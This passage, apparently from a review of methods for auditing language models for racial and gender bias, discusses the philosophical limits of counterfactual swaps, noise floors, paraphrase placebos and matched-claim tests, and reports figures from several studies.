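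Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that changing one arrow can leave the others intact. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. One could draw an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and then, on paper, replace Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. The graph would still treat "Catholic" as the same cause, with the same effects on everything else. But if all Catholics made this switch, the word would no longer mean what it means now. Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than a separate effect of Catholicism, much as hydrogen is part of water.

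They make the same point about the Berkeley admissions graph, which has an arrow from sex to choice of department. They argue that the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in society. A graph that treats that expectation as a later effect of a bare trait called sex leaves out the reason people worry about sex discrimination.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, examine which of the main theories of race allow a counterfactual. Sceptics think that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists think that race can't be separated from the social hierarchy that produced it. The remaining theory, that race is a biological trait, would make race easy to switch, but scientists have largely discredited it. They don't reject counterfactuals altogether, but they ask developers to state which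 theory of race they rely on, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

These arguments weaken swap tests less than they weaken the full counterfactuals of Kusner and colleagues. Recomputing a woman's career as if she were a man requires a view about which parts of her life would stay the same, whereas a swap test can replace "she" with "he" without settling what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also accept that researchers can vary one feature of an individual and observe what a decision-maker does, but the objection rules out calling the result the effect of sex alone.

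Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audit studies can be good evidence of discrimination, but only because most people already agree that the applicants being compared deserve the same response, given their qualifications. The experiment can't resolve disagreement about what they deserve. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. If the man gets fewer offers, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect people to wear. The same goes for a model that changes its advice when "she wore a skirt to the interview" becomes "he wore a skirt to the interview".

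### Perceived race and bundles of race

Social scientists who want to keep using experiments have two main replies. One, from Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), is to study how other people perceive a person's traits instead of the traits themselves. The subject of the experiment is then the decision-maker, such as an employer or prosecutor, and the treatment is what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers can ask what the shopkeeper would have done on perceiving a White customer, without having to imagine Eddie Murphy growing up White.

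This makes the causal question well defined and sets its starting point at the moment the decision-maker perceives the person's race. Everything that happened before then, including schooling and past jobs, counts as background that an experimenter may hold constant. The answer therefore excludes any harm that racism did earlier in the person's life. A swap test has the same limit when it leaves career gaps in place.

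The approach also relies on assumptions that Kohler-Hausmann sets out. One is that how a decision-maker treats one candidate doesn't depend on which candidates other decision-makers see. Testers of language models can easily ensure this by running each prompt in a separate conversation. Another is that it doesn't matter how the perception came about. This is much less plausible, because "Race: Black" and "Jamal" may lead a model to quite different assumptions about a person. This is the same problem Hernán and VanderWeele describe, except that the perception, rather than the treatment, has several versions.

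Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because people disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) develops a similar objection using the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest file. Perceiving the suspect as Black might include forming beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. If it does, a researcher who gives the Black and White suspects the same stated income removes part of the effect of perceiving race. If it doesn't, the researcher rightly removes a distraction. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think perceiving race is often inseparable from forming such beliefs. They say researchers have to decide what belongs to the perception of race, and defend that decision, before the experiment can mean anything.

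The amount of detail in a prompt can therefore affect the flip rate. If the prompt is only "a Black man wants a loan," the model has to infer his income, and race may influence the inference. Stating his income removes the need for that inference, so it may well produce fewer flips, even though the model's associations with the word "Black" are exactly the same. The flip rate from detailed prompts is the better guide for a bank that always supplies full files, while the rate from short prompts is the better guide for a chatbot whose users write a single line.

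Sen and Wasow (2016) give the other reply in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. They argue that researchers should treat race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect, name and neighbourhood, instead of a single fixed trait. A researcher can show people a cue for one element, or compare members of the same group who differ in one. Kohler-Hausmann reports that Sen and Wasow also prefer to call the treatment in such experiments a signal, because researchers control what they show people but not what people perceive. This distinction is useful for testing language models because, in the hiring study *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the models identified fewer than half of the Black names as Black.

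Their approach allows precise claims about single elements, such as "Replacing Greg with Jamal lowered the approval rate by 5 points", which another tester can check. It can't establish the effect of race as a whole, since the elements may interact and nobody has a complete list of them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could also reply that a dialect affects how people are treated only because of its place in the bundle, so studying it alone leaves out the source of its effect. These limits seem tolerable for testing a model, because a developer who knows that names cause more trouble than dialect knows where to start, even without a theory of race.

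### Sentences that say "White"

Explicit labels avoid the problem of class signals in names, but in one study that used them, language models were, surprisingly, unusually likely to misclassify sentences about White people as negative. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled the same sentences with words for six groups (African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White) and had the models classify each sentence as negative, neutral or positive.

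Kohankhaki and colleagues used three sets of templates:

- The Amazon set has 3,300 sentences, divided equally between negative, neutral and positive. A neutral one is "Everything I know about White culture I've learned from my mother."
- NS-Prompts has 48,840 sentences based on descriptions of occupations in Wikipedia, with a racial adjective added before the job title. All of them are neutral, so any other answer is an error.
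- The Regard set has 5,555 sentences that describe a person in a favourable, neutral or unfavourable way, for example as having been a pimp.

For each group they calculated two false-positive rates. The negative one is the share of neutral and positive sentences that a model calls negative, and the positive one is the share of neutral and negative sentences that it calls positive. A group's gap is its own rate minus the average across the six groups:

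gap for group g = FPR<sub>g</sub> − average FPR

If a group's negative-sentiment gap is above zero and its positive-sentiment gap is below zero, the model rates text mentioning that group more negatively than text mentioning the others. The groups share the same templates, so the difference between two groups' rates is similar to a net shift.

In the main experiment, Kohankhaki and colleagues trained eleven models, five times each, to classify sentiment, using 11,855 labelled sentences from another dataset. On the Amazon set, most models had a negative-sentiment gap for White significantly above zero, and all had a positive-sentiment gap significantly below zero. On NS-Prompts, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models called neutral sentences about White people negative unusually often, but all the models called these sentences positive less often than sentences about other groups. The Regard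 set showed a similar pattern with smaller gaps.

The table gives the distance between the groups with the highest and lowest rates for each model, averaged over the three sets, in percentage points:

| Model | Negative-sentiment errors | Positive-sentiment errors |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-125M | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 19.8 | 15.4 |
| OPT-125M | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| OPT-350M | 11.8 | 13.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 10.4 | 12.8 |
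| OPT-6.7B | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| OPT-13B | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2 | 14.1 |

White was the highest or lowest of the six groups in 58% of the comparisons for negative errors and in all of the comparisons for positive errors. If each group had been equally likely to be highest or lowest, the figure would have been 33%.

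The extra training might have caused this, so Kohankhaki and colleagues also asked six models directly for the sentiment of the Amazon sentences, with and without worked examples. The results were noisier, but the same pattern appeared in most settings for both White and African American sentences. Random mistakes by weak models don't seem to explain the pattern either, because the models' accuracy varied widely, up to 92.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B, while the pattern for White stayed largely the same.

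### Why the word might matter

Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that these results reflect markedness rather than prejudice against White people. Markedness is a linguistics term for stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. English speakers often write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. In text from mostly White countries, writers likewise tend to mention race when a person isn't White. Such text describes many White cartoonists but rarely contains the phrase "a White cartoonist", and a model trained on it may make more errors on sentences with unusual phrases like that one.

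If they are right, the pattern should also appear for other groups that writers treat as the default. Kohankhaki and colleagues tested this on sexuality and gender with the prompted models. Sentences about heterosexual people and about men showed the same pattern as sentences about White people, although the gaps for men were statistically significant somewhat less often. Developers had noticed related oddities years before. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that OpenAI's GPT-3 tended to write less positive text when a prompt mentioned White people than when it mentioned other races.

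This evidence fits the hypothesis but does not test the mechanism. Kohankhaki and colleagues say a proper test would probably mean training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race consistently, then measuring the gaps again. They haven't done this because it would be very expensive. There is at least one other plausible explanation. Writers who do use the word "White" about people are often discussing racism, so a model could have learned to link the word with unpleasant subjects. These experiments don't show whether the gaps come from that association or from unfamiliarity with the word.

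It is also unclear how much of this applies to current systems. All the models are small by today's standards, and all but two were base versions, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. For the other two, Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which were among the six prompted models, Kohankhaki and colleagues used versions trained to follow instructions. Llama-3-8B, the newest of the eleven models in the main experiment, had the smallest gaps for negative errors and tied for the smallest for positive ones.

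The result still complicates swap tests. African American sentences often had gaps in the same direction as White ones, and many testers who saw only the African American gaps would have taken them as evidence of prejudice. If the White gap comes from odd phrasing, some of the African American gap could too. Because the two gaps point the same way, a test that only swapped "Black" and "White" could find a small net shift in a model that scores both kinds of sentence too negatively.

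The White gap could be harmful even if it is an artefact. A hospital form with the entry "Race: White" gives the model the same word, so the word can affect the output in real use, whether or not the effect reflects the model's associations with White people.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding a version without a label, so that "a CEO" is compared with both "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO", or a version with a neutral placeholder where the race would go. Placebo edits, which reword a prompt in ways that should not affect the answer, serve a similar purpose. However, a model may take the unlabelled "a CEO" to mean a White man, or some mixture of people that nobody can specify. Ideally, Kohankhaki and colleagues would use real texts whose authors or subjects have stated their own group, instead of inserting labels. These texts would have natural phrasing, but they would differ in content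 as well as in group, which is the problem that swapping words was supposed to solve.

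## Experiments that compare demographic swaps with harmless edits

A tester can find out how many flips a demographic swap itself causes by comparing its flip rate with the rates from rerunning the same prompts unchanged and from running them with placebo edits.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model approves a certain loan application with probability p on each run. Two runs differ if the first approves and the second refuses, or the reverse. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

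chance that two runs differ = 2p(1 − p)

If a model has a 90% chance of approving each application, a gender swap test will show a flip rate of about 18% even if the model ignores gender completely. This baseline, called the noise floor, reaches its maximum of 50% when the model is equally likely to approve or reject each application.

The baseline rises when a tester compares more than two versions. At p = 0.9, four runs will not all agree 34% of the time, so anyone checking whether a model treats four racial groups identically should expect that much disagreement by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of decisions by AI agents, warns that testers can mistake noise for bias if they don't correct for the number of versions.

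*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor for AI agents that make a series of decisions about a hospital patient. Each of 16 invented cases was run ten times unchanged. With the main model, a given decision differed between two runs of the same case 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. The averages for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Most of the noise came from a few borderline decisions, since the main model chose the same way all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision.

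Testers can reduce the noise by setting a model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero. This removed all disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model on another company's servers still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. (For the same reason, Young and Matthews ran 500 of their triage cases twice at temperature zero.)

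### Why a real difference adds so few flips

Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.9 when it is about a man and 0.8 when it is about a woman. On independent runs,

approved as a man, refused as a woman = 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

refused as a man, approved as a woman = 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

The flip rate is 26% and the net shift against women is 10 percentage points. But the noise floor is 18% for the man's version and 32% for the woman's, an average of 25%. A ten-point disadvantage has added one point to the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove the general rule for a yes-or-no decision:

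expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (difference between the two probabilities)²

A tester who measured the noise floor only on the woman's version would even find that the swap caused fewer flips than a rerun (26% versus 32%). A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore poor evidence that a model is fair.

The direction of the flips is much more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, a tester would expect about 180 flips against women and 80 against men, an imbalance that chance would almost never produce. McNemar's test is the standard check and needs only one run of each version. It can miss effects that go against women on some prompts and against men on others, because they cancel out.

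Testers also have to make the reruns comparable with the swaps. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, the model ministral-3 14B changed its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid in 17.1% of reruns, but in only 7.6% of pairs that differed in the patient's race or sex. The rate was lower for the swapped pairs because each pair shared a seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, while the reruns used different seeds. When the swapped pairs also used different seeds, their flip rate was 18.8%.

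The larger of that study's two experiments covered 24 combinations of model and settings. When every run used a different seed, changing race or sex altered answers more often than rerunning the same prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases

A demographic swap may cause more flips than a rerun of the same prompt because the model is sensitive to wording in general, since every swap changes particular words along with the attribute. Yang and colleagues therefore compare swaps with paraphrases, a placebo edit that works for almost any prompt.

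They took 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, keeping only questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should make no difference. In one version of each question they swapped all the gender words. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reworded a randomly chosen sentence while preserving its meaning. Two models based on the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 answered the questions:

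| Model | Flip rate after gender swap | Flip rate after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

For the smaller model, the difference is about seven questions out of 919. To judge whether it could be chance, Yang and colleagues drew 919 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculated both flip rates. They did this 10,000 times. The gender swap caused no more flips than the paraphrase in 27% of the draws, and the usual cut-off is 5%. Since rewording a sentence had nearly the same effect as swapping gender, the 14.9% flip rate doesn't by itself show that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

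For the larger model, the figure was 3.8%, so gender words had an effect beyond that of rewording. This additional effect was 1.4 percentage points, much smaller than the raw flip rate of 7.4%. The model was also less sensitive to both kinds of edit, which makes a small additional effect easier to detect.

### Why the placebo must match the swap in size

Larger edits cause more flips. Yang and colleagues had a small Llama model from Meta decide whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A gender swap often changes only a few tokens. Comparing it with a paraphrase that changes a fifth of the text will therefore understate the effect of gender, while comparing it with one that changes too little will overstate it.

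For each prompt, Yang and colleagues therefore counted how many tokens the demographic edit changed. They then had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed almost exactly the same share of tokens, allowing up to 50 attempts. In a 58-token message about arm pain, the gender swap changed one token. The matching paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

The problem is worse when a test adds demographic information instead of swapping it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares medical questions with and without a demographic phrase at the beginning, and 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) changed. Some of those answers might have changed with any added phrase, demographic or not.

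### Reanalysing a study of medical advice

Yang and colleagues applied their method to MedPerturb, a 2025 dataset of 100 patient descriptions, some written by GPT-4 and some posted on Reddit. Its creators had reported that changes to gender and writing style affected language models' treatment decisions more than they affected human experts' decisions. For each patient, a model answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests.

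Yang and colleagues tested four edits on two Llama models. Two edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, one added uncertain phrases such as "I think", and one made the language more colourful. They compared each edit with matched paraphrases on five measures of change, including the flip rate. With three questions, this made 120 tests. At a 5% cut-off, chance alone would produce about six significant results, so they used a stricter cut-off of about 0.4%, which reduced the expected number to half a result.

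All five significant tests were for colourful language in the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the flip rate was 17 percentage points higher for colourful language than for its paraphrases. Some of those paraphrases changed less text than the colourful edits, which may have slightly inflated the difference. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question in either model.

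They repeated the comparison with a cruder placebo, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to the start of the prompt. Gender still had no significant effect. Colourful and uncertain language now appeared to have several significant effects, but these edits changed far more of the text than the added sentence did.

Yang and colleagues would have reached quite different conclusions if they had compared the edits only with reruns. They collected ten answers to every version of every prompt and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than random variation could explain. It did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two for gender swaps in the larger model. In 12 of those 14, including both for gender, the effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase. However, the two comparisons use different statistics,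 and the paraphrase comparison is more demanding in other ways, so the paraphrase baseline may not explain the different result in all 12 cases.

### Checking that the method can detect anything

The method might have found so few effects because it is too strict to detect them. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender words and asked "Is this patient male?". The answer changed for 87% of patients in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was just past the cut-off for significance. In the larger model, the extra year made little difference on any measure.

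The positive control is an easy test, though, because nearly every answer should change when the question is about gender itself. A bias in medical advice might affect only a few patients in a hundred. If a swap and a paraphrase each flip about 10% of 100 prompts, independently of each other, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their flip rates by about 4 percentage points. The swap would need to flip roughly 11 points more prompts than the paraphrase to pass the strict cut-off. A flip-rate test on 100 patients would probably miss a bias half that size, which would still matter in a hospital.

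### Race in pain treatment and other decisions

Q-Pain, published in 2021, consists of pain cases in which the tester can vary the patient's race and gender. The paper reported that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was more likely to refuse pain relief to some groups than to others, with Asian men faring worst. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 cases. The probability of refusal differed significantly in five of 28 comparisons between pairs of groups. The matched paraphrase also had a significant effect in four of those five comparisons, and in 18 of the 28 overall, so the model seems to have been sensitive to rewording in general.

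This is weaker evidence against racial bias than it first appears, because two edits can both have detectable effects without the effects being equally large. In three of the five significant comparisons, the model refused Asian men 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the other group (Hispanic men, Black men or Asian women). General sensitivity to wording doesn't obviously explain why the same group did worse each time, although all three comparisons use the same answers about Asian men. Yang and colleagues also ran a test that took the direction of the differences into account, and found no significant race effect relative to paraphrases in GPT-2 or two newer models. But that test compared only Black and Asian men with White men, so it left out the pairs with the largest gaps.

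DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark, asks for yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios, each about a 60-year-old White man, and changed his gender, race or age in 14 ways. They measured the effects in log-odds:

log-odds of yes = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the probability of "yes" and ln is the natural logarithm. Log-odds are zero when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Making the man Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger Llama model, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. Making him 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. None of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase in either of two Llama models. The original audit used a different model, Claude 2.0, so this doesn't overturn its result.

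### A bias that rarely changes an answer

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias that barely showed in the flip rate. They gave two Alibaba models biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset and asked which profession each person had. Among 4,472 biographies, a gender swap changed the answers of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography's subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which reduces the odds by almost 40%.

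The model answers "professor" whenever the log-odds are above zero, so what a shift of −0.5 does depends on how certain the model was:

| Log-odds before | Probability of "professor" before | Probability after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.99997% | 99.99995% | Professor both times |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | Professor both times |
| 0.3 | 57% | 45% | Changes to nurse |

Biographies usually make a person's profession obvious. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so few biographies were near the threshold. If the log-odds followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 15, only about 1.3% of biographies would be between 0 and 0.5, where this shift changes the answer.

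Yang and colleagues estimated the shift with a regression, which finds the number that best describes a consistent effect. Let d be +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. Let Δ be the log-odds of "professor" for the swapped biography minus those for its paraphrase. Then

Δ = β × d + random error

The regression coefficient β is the average shift towards "professor" when a swap changes a man to a woman. Because d is always +1 or −1, the best estimate of β is the average of d × Δ. Suppose one man's log-odds fall by 0.8 when he becomes a woman, and one woman's rise by 0.2 when she becomes a man. The two products are −0.8 and −0.2, so the estimate of β is −0.5. Random changes tend to cancel out in this average, while a small but consistent shift remains. The estimates were −0.49 for Qwen3-32B and −0.52 for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and both are extremely unlikely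 to be due to chance.

Another of their measures, Jensen-Shannon divergence, captures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Let P be the model's probabilities for the original prompt, Q those for the edited prompt, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from M, is the sum over all possible answers of the answer's probability under P times log₂(probability under P ÷ probability under M). JSD is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the probability of "yes" under M is 0.90 and the JSD is about 0.02.

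In simulations with effects of known size, JSD detected moderate effects far more reliably than the flip rate did. In the biographies, gender swaps produced an average JSD only 0.005 higher than paraphrases did. The sample was large enough to make this difference statistically clear, but JSD doesn't show who is at a disadvantage, because it is the same whether "yes" becomes more or less likely. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,724 other biographies, the smaller model's JSD and regression results were still significant, but its excess flip rate was not.

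A shift of 0.5 would rarely matter to someone who uses the model only to label obvious professors and nurses. It could matter more if an employer used similar scores to rank candidates, since a small shift can reverse the order of two closely scored candidates without changing any yes-or-no answer. Both JSD and this regression require the model's probabilities, which some companies, including Anthropic, don't provide.

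### What a null result leaves open

The paraphrases are a weak point because rewording a sentence in a medical case can change its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable, and a good doctor might respond to that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this would inflate the effect of the paraphrases, which serve as the placebo, so a demographic effect would have to be larger to stand out. They therefore interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the swaps from paraphrases, not as evidence that gender or race had no effect.

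In the first MedQA result, gender swaps caused 0.8 percentage points more flips than paraphrases in the smaller model, with no excess in 27% of the random draws. If the draws followed a bell curve, about 95% of them would fall between −1.8 and 3.4 points. The data are therefore compatible with gender having no additional effect, and also with gender swaps changing about three more diagnoses in every hundred than paraphrases do.

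Comparing the sizes of changes also ignores their direction. A gender swap and a paraphrase can have the same flip rate even if only the gender swap shifts answers against women overall. The DiscrimEval reanalysis has this limitation. In both models, all four changes from White to another race made "yes" more likely on average. The tests showed that these edits didn't move the answers significantly further than paraphrases did, but they didn't test whether the edits moved them more consistently in one direction.

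A model may be unfit for use even if demographic swaps change its answers no more often than paraphrases do. If 15% of diagnoses change with the patient's gender, and nearly as many change when someone rewords a sentence, the model is unreliable for everyone. This problem needs a different remedy, because training the model to ignore gender would do little to reduce its sensitivity to wording.

A null result is more informative if the tester also shows how large an effect the data rule out, which is called equivalence testing. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, models rated the pain of otherwise identical patients on a scale from 0 to 10. On the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out average differences of more than about a quarter of a point from the ratings for White men. For decisions to offer an opioid, the data ruled out only differences of more than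 16 percentage points across all comparisons, and that margin is too wide to be reassuring. The few differences that were significant after correction within a single model all involved higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

### Other experiments with placebo edits

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 have used placebo edits, with mixed results. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so software can find the résumés closest to a job advertisement. Changing the gender or race that a name suggested pushed an average of 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. The placebo edits replaced a name with an equally common one from the same group, added ten typos, or replaced line breaks with spaces. The models were sometimes as sensitive to these edits as to the demographic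 ones.

General fragility doesn't explain all of Seshadri and colleagues' results. They also looked at which group appeared most often among the top 10% of résumés. With an embedding model from Mistral, White men were the largest group 73% of the time and White women 5% of the time. With a model from Cohere, White women were the largest group 48% of the time and Black men 4% of the time. Random sensitivity to small edits wouldn't favour the same group so consistently.

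Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties between races therefore can't be taken as a sign of fairness, because the models gave equal ranks to near-identical applications whatever the difference was. When asked in an open question what such requests were for, the models described them as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, for the hobby version as well as the racial one.

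The more informative test mixed applications of different quality, so that no single request looked like an audit. Across this test and two other ways of asking, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether they could have detected a bias by adding artificial biases of known size to the triage rankings. They measured an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. With extra data, they ruled out a hiring penalty as large as one that an earlier study had found in charity decisions, but they couldn't rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

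In one experiment, demographic words had a larger average effect than a placebo. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" at the same point in multiple-choice questions about people. For example, a college counsellor advises a man and a woman, and the model has to say which of them wants to study science. The added word is irrelevant to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more correct answers, adding "standing" lowered the average score of five models by 0.008. Adding "White" raised it by 0.025, and adding "Black" raised it by 0.102.

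The averages combine models that responded differently. "Black" raised the scores of GPT-5-mini and two versions of a DeepSeek model by between 0.12 and 0.20, but in two Qwen models it had no more effect than "standing". Zhang and colleagues also used only one placebo word and gave no margins of error for the comparison. If the effect is real, it is an odd bias, because mentioning that people were Black made the answers more accurate. The word may have made the question look like a test of bias, leading the models to answer more carefully.

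## Experiments that test whether a flip reflects a stereotype

Even if placebo edits show that a demographic label changes a model's answers more than rewording does, the change isn't necessarily a mistake, because groups sometimes differ in the quantity the model has to predict.

Suppose 60% of people over 60 believe a certain news claim and 40% of people under 35 do. A model given only a person's age is most accurate if it predicts belief for everyone over 60 and disbelief for everyone under 35. With equal numbers in each group, it will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% without using age. But swapping the age flips every prediction, so the flip rate is 100% even though the groups differ by only 20 points. If the figures were 70% and 60% instead, the most accurate model would predict belief for everyone, and the flip rate would be zero.

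A model can therefore have a high flip rate even when it relies on accurate statistics about demographic groups. Researchers have tried to address this by testing models on cases where the demographic label carries no information, or by measuring how much human groups really differ and comparing that with the effect of the swap.

### Claims on which the groups agree

Borah and colleagues used cases where the label carries no information. They asked models to predict whether a particular American judged a news claim true or false. The human answers came from 318 people who each judged three claims and 409 people who each judged the same 100 claims. The prompt gave the model a persona with one attribute: gender, age group (up to 35, or 60 and over), rural or urban home, or whether the person completed high school.

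They ran three analyses:

- Utility: give the model only the claim and the attribute, swap the attribute, and count flips on the original data.
- Shortcut reliance: count flips on a subset of claims where the two groups' human answers had the same distribution.
- Complementarity: describe the persona's likely beliefs using survey data, withhold 70% of those statements, and compare the model's predictions with and without the attribute.

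Matched answers help because a flip on a matched claim always makes the model less accurate for one of the groups, unless people are evenly split. Suppose 70% of people reject a claim, whether or not they finished high school. The best prediction is that everyone rejects it. A model that predicts rejection for those who finished and belief for those who didn't will be right about 70% of the first group but only 30% of the second.

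The table shows flip rates for the seven models. The first column uses the original data and the others use matched claims:

| Model | Education, original data | Education | Living area | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.2% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 0% | 3.0% |
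| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8% | 16.7% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 22.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.5% | 33.3% | 6.3% | 13.9% | 8.3% |

Llama-3-8B changed about a third of its answers with the person's education, both on the original data and on claims where education made no difference. If it were using education only where education helps, the second rate should have been lower. Its accuracy points the same way. Adding an attribute to the prompt, without any information about beliefs, lowered the share of human judgments it predicted correctly from 57.5% to 56.9% in the smaller dataset and from 93.3% to 91.7% in the larger one. (These figures average over the attributes, so education alone might have done better or worse.)

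In the complementarity analysis, adding the attribute changed between 0.4% and 12.3% of predictions, depending on the model and the attribute. Qwen became more accurate with every attribute, and Mistral-7B and Grok-4-Fast became more accurate with most. The other models often became less accurate, especially with education and living area.

The smaller flip rates in the table are hard to interpret because Borah and colleagues' main comparison has no placebo edits. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had two Claude models do a similar task, predicting people's answers to US survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the predictions, compared with 1% to 3% for a rerun. Some of the flips in the table could therefore reflect sensitivity to wording in general.

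Matching is also limited because nothing in the prompt indicates that a claim is matched. The model may have learned a pattern that holds for most claims and applied it to one where it fails. That is still a mistake about the claim, and overextending a generalisation is much of what people mean by stereotyping. But it is different from producing a group difference that exists nowhere.

If few people without a high-school education judged a claim, their answers could also match the other group's by chance, even if the two groups differ in the wider population. In a separate analysis of this data by topic, one of Borah and colleagues' education comparisons is based on only six cases.

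### What 36 cases can show

The matched subsets are small. The unrounded age rates include 2.78% and 13.89%, which are 1 and 5 out of 36. The education rates also fit 36 cases, but they fit 12 or 24 too. The gender rates imply about 168 cases and the living-area rates about 80.

If Llama-3-8B flipped on 12 of 36 education pairs, the uncertainty is considerable. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases, known as the Wilson interval, is

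(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 12/36 and n = 36, it runs from 20% to 50%. The near-identical rate on the original data, 32.5%, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since the true rate on matched claims could be well below or well above it.

Mistral-7B's flip rate of zero is also uncertain. The result is compatible with a true rate of 8%, or one matched claim in every 12 or 13. At that rate, the chance of seeing no flips in 36 pairs would be 0.92³⁶, or about 5%.

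The evidence for a difference between the two models is much stronger. Assuming both answered the same 36 pairs, only Llama-3-8B flipped on 12 of them, and Mistral-7B never flipped alone. If the models were equally prone to flipping, the probability of a 12–0 split in either direction would be 2 × (½)¹², or 1 in 2,048. These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but several pairs about the same claim would not be.

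### Stereotyped reasons without flips

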